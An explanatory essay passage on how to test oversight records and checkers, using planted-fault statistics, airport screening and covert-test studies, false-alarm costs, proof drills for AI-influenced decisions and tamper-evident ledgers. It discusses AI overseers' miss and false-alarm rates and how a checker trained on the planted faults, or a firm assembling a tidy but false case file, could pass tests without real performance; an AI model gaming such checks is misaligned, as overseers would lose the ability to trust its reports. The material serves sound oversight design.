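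Suppose a checker finds every planted fault. That doesn't mean the checker finds everything, because a checker who misses a few could have been lucky. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of missing none of n faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might call the risk zero.

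| Faults planted, none missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A perfect score on 30 faults supports only the claim that the miss rate is below 10%, and it takes a perfect score on 300 to support a claim that it is below 1%. One miss among the 30 would raise the upper limit to about 15%.

The formula also assumes that the planted faults are independent. If a tester makes 300 of them by varying ten basic mistakes, a checker who knows those ten will find all 300. The test is then closer to one with ten faults, for which the exact limit is about 26%.

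### When the plants are too easy

The larger problem is that the limit applies only to faults like the planted ones. Suppose the checker finds every real fault that resembles a planted one, but only 40% of the faults of a kind nobody thought to plant, and real faults are split evenly between the two groups. The checker finds all 300 planted faults, so the company announces a miss rate below 1%, when the real rate is 30%. If the records contain 100 real faults a year, the company expects to miss at most one but misses 30. Planting 3,000 faults of the same kinds would make the error worse, because the company would announce a miss rate below 0.1% while the real rate stayed at 30%.

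Airport data show a milder version of this. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. In an earlier study the paper cites, screeners judged about a third of the images at one airport to be unrealistic.

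Screeners who found more of the planted images also found more of the real items, so the scores could be used to identify weak screeners, even though they overstated everyone's performance. A company can probably use planted faults in the same way, to compare two checkers or follow one over time, but it shouldn't report the score as the share of real faults its checkers catch. These comparisons require many planted faults. At this airport, about 100 images per screener gave a minimally reliable ranking at first, but 189 were necessary by the end of the study, when most screeners were finding nearly all of them.

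Planting test items can also change how well checkers perform. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, and the airport put a planted item in 2.9% of bags partly to counter this. Checkers may therefore miss more once the planting stops than they did during the programme. Planting can do harm too, because a screener who learns that a bag contains no planted item may wrongly assume it contains no threat.

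### Counting the false alarms

A checker who rejects every record will find every planted fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about testing how well people check AI's work, warns that counting only the errors caught "rewards suspicion" and recommends putting true but surprising statements beside the errors. For reasoning records, this means including sound cases that look odd, such as an honest repair with a clumsy explanation.

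Airports often lack the data for the false alarm half of this test. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false alarm rate because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of those for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid.

To see why it matters, take 10,000 records a month, of which 100 are bad, and two invented checkers.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
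|---|---|---|
| Bad records found | 99 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Good records wrongly flagged | 3,960 (40%) | 198 (2%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 2.4% | 31% |

On a test with only planted faults, A looks better. The choice should depend on the costs:

total cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

If each false alarm costs $20 of someone's time, A's false alarms cost $75,240 more than B's, and A prevents nine more misses. A is the better choice only if a miss costs more than about $8,360. This assumes that someone would read A's 4,059 flags as carefully as B's 288, which is doubtful.

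Psychologists separate a checker's skill from its readiness to reject with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(share of bad records flagged) − z(share of good records flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Checker A scores 2.6 and checker B scores 3.3, so B is better at telling good records from bad ones, while A is only more inclined to reject records.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured this trade-off in AI overseers. Giving them a detailed trace of how another model had worked reduced their misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. In a batch of 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means seven fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, or 15 more false alarms for each extra flaw caught. Real work usually contains fewer flaws. If only 1% of the items were flawed and the rates stayed the same, there would be nearly 1,500 more false alarms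 for each extra flaw caught.

### Following a bad verdict

Testing the last link takes no special equipment. Someone lists the decisions the record was supposed to inform and counts those that managers delayed, changed or reversed because of it. Attributing a change to the record is hard, since managers may have had other reasons. One solution is to have them write down a provisional decision before they see the verdict. Suppose they then change course after 12 of 20 bad verdicts (60%) and 9 of 180 good ones (5%). A bad verdict then makes a change 55 percentage points more likely.

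A low total isn't necessarily a failure, since there may have been few bad verdicts. Starting with the bad verdicts and following each one is therefore more informative.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested this at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers. According to GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), TSA's inspectors had submitted nine security weaknesses to a new process for fixing them since 2015. TSA had formally resolved none of them by September 2018. In some cases, the agency took up to seven months just to decide which office was responsible. TSA may have reduced some of the risks informally, but the process had no deadlines, so nobody had to explain the delay.

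The test also depends on what counts as a consequence. In 2020, a court ordered New York's police to set up an early-warning system for officers who made illegal stops, and the department formed a committee to review them. The NYPD Monitor (2025) said it had earlier found the system ineffective in changing officers' behaviour. Counting only the committee's reviews would have made the system look effective, so the count should cover what officers did afterwards.

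### Proof drills

A regulator with little time can start with a single case. Bouzoukas (2026), in *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, proposes that organisations regularly pick one recent decision that an AI system influenced and try to reconstruct it from their records before a deadline. The result should be a short case file that an independent reviewer can follow from beginning to end. It needs four parts:

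- what happened, with times: the input, the system's output, any human edits and the action taken;
- what was running: the model version, its instructions and main settings, and who approved any important changes;
- what the outcome relied on: the inputs that mattered and where they came from, in a form the reviewer can verify;
- who was responsible: the named owner, the checks that took place, how the system was performing at the time, and the reasons for any later changes.

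Bouzoukas imagines a firm whose AI tool sorts customer complaints, including some about safety. A reviewer asks why one complaint got a low priority. The firm can supply an ethics statement and a governance chart, but no timestamped record that links the complaint, the tool's output and any human review. A drill would have revealed this gap before the reviewer asked.

To keep the work manageable, a drill covers only cases where the AI's output changed something important, such as a complaint's priority. Bouzoukas suggests a starting deadline of 72 hours for some kinds of work, adjusted according to risk. A firm that can't produce the file hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, but somebody has to fix the gap and the firm has to repeat the drill.

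This is a sensible exercise, though the essay reports no trial of it. A drill mainly tests whether records exist and fit together, so a firm could pass with a complete, tidy file in which the explanation is false. The regulator can make that harder by choosing the case itself and comparing part of the file with evidence from elsewhere, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. It should also choose more than one case. Even a firm that passes 30 drills on random cases could be unable to reconstruct nearly one case in ten, by the same arithmetic as for planted faults.

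A firm that has 72 hours to assemble a file could also alter it in that time. In the ledger that Ojewale and colleagues designed, each entry carries a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so anyone who edits an old entry breaks the chain. An insider could recalculate the whole chain, so it makes sense to lodge some of the codes with an outsider. Neither measure ensures that an entry was true when it was written.

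### Choices in writing a requirement

Drafters of a requirement must decide whether checkers should get the raw trace or a summary. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests shortening or removing the trace when it makes an AI overseer too suspicious, or having one model verify the trace while another judges the result. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described also cut false alarms by up to 32 points. But a producer who writes the summary can leave out the worst part. It seems best to keep the raw trace and give the checker a short version with every claim linked to a passage in the original. A planted-fault test with half the cases in each form can determine which form works better for a particular checker.

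Storing text is cheap, so for most organisations the choice is whether to read every record or only a sample. Personal data is an exception, and Ojewale and colleagues prefer logging facts about an exchange to logging its full text. The rule should specify how to draw the sample, because the method can change the result considerably. The NYPD Monitor's audits for 2025 took a fixed number of videos from each category of encounter, and 26% of the stops in them had no report. After the team weighted the categories by how common they were across the city, the figure fell to 18%.

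A good form probably needs both fixed fields and free text. The ledger has fixed fields for the time, the person or program responsible, the type of event and the model involved, plus an open field for details. Facts that someone can check against another source belong in fixed fields. A tick box for "high crime area" might have worked if supervisors had regularly compared the ticks with crime figures. Reasons belong in free text, where readers can at least recognize stock phrases.

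How much to publish is harder to settle, because revealing what a checker misses could help people get past it. GAO's reports on airport screening offer a reasonable compromise. The detection rates are classified, but the public versions disclose that some tests were unreliable and that the nine weaknesses were still unresolved. An AI developer could similarly publish how many faults it planted, who chose them and how many findings remain unresolved, and show the details only to auditors. For documents that must stay private, Ojewale and colleagues suggest publishing a signed reference and a code for each one, so that an auditor who later sees a document can confirm that nobody has replaced it.

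### How the tests decay

Tests of a record can fail in the same ways as the record itself. The crudest failure is when the people being tested are warned in advance. SecurityInfoWatch's *Screeners Not Finding Most Fake Bombs* reports that screeners at the airport in Jackson, Mississippi, knew about covert tests in 2004 before they happened. The screeners had descriptions of the undercover investigators and knew what they would carry and where.

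Tests can also stop being secret without anyone intending it. GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016) describes how local TSA staff ran covert tests at their own airports. Officials at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. When TSA hired a contractor to repeat the tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than in the local tests, so the earlier scores were probably too high.

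After TSA showed local managers the contractor's results and kept the contractor on for another six months, the gap narrowed. This suggests that having outsiders repeat a check helps, as it did in Gujarat. But GAO found in 2019 that TSA still couldn't ensure the quality of the tests that airport staff ran. By then TSA had begun moving those tests to its inspection office, which had a better record.

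Checkers can also learn to recognise the plants. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its images every year, yet scores kept rising, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilful or had learned the pictures. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%. An AI checker could learn the plants much faster if its developer trained it on them, so its trainers shouldn't have access to the test set.

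Sometimes a test stops and nobody is alarmed by the missing results. In 2013, 14% of American airports sent TSA no data on planted images. The NYPD Monitor's *Resource Hub* lists an April 2026 letter about the department's failure to audit stops by its citywide Community Response Team. *NYPD units continued unconstitutional stops in 2025, federal monitor finds* (Powelson, 2026) reports that the city's specialised patrol units, including Community Response Teams, regularly made illegal stops in 2025. A regulator should therefore treat a missing result as a failed one until somebody explains it.

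The most useful warning sign is a growing gap between scores on routine tests and scores on a few harder tests run by outsiders. If checkers find 98% of the faults planted in routine tests but only 60% of those in the outsiders' surprise tests, the routine faults are out of date. This works only if the people who design the tests don't gain from high scores.

### Retiring a record

If a requirement fails the test, the organisation should fix the step that failed and set a date for a second test. If it fails again, whether to abolish it depends on the record's other uses. Investigators may need the record later, as they needed the unread transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in, or filling it in may make people more careful, as a surgical checklist can. In either case, the organisation can keep the record but stop citing it as proof of safety.

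If nobody can name such a use, a trial can settle the question. The organisation drops the form in a randomly chosen half of its offices and compares errors or injuries over the following year. Where serious harm is too rare to count, it can plant faults and compare how many each half catches. If the offices without the form do just as well, the organisation can drop it everywhere. Dropping a form that takes 5,000 employees ten minutes a week would free about 830 hours a week, roughly the working time of 20 full-time inspectors.
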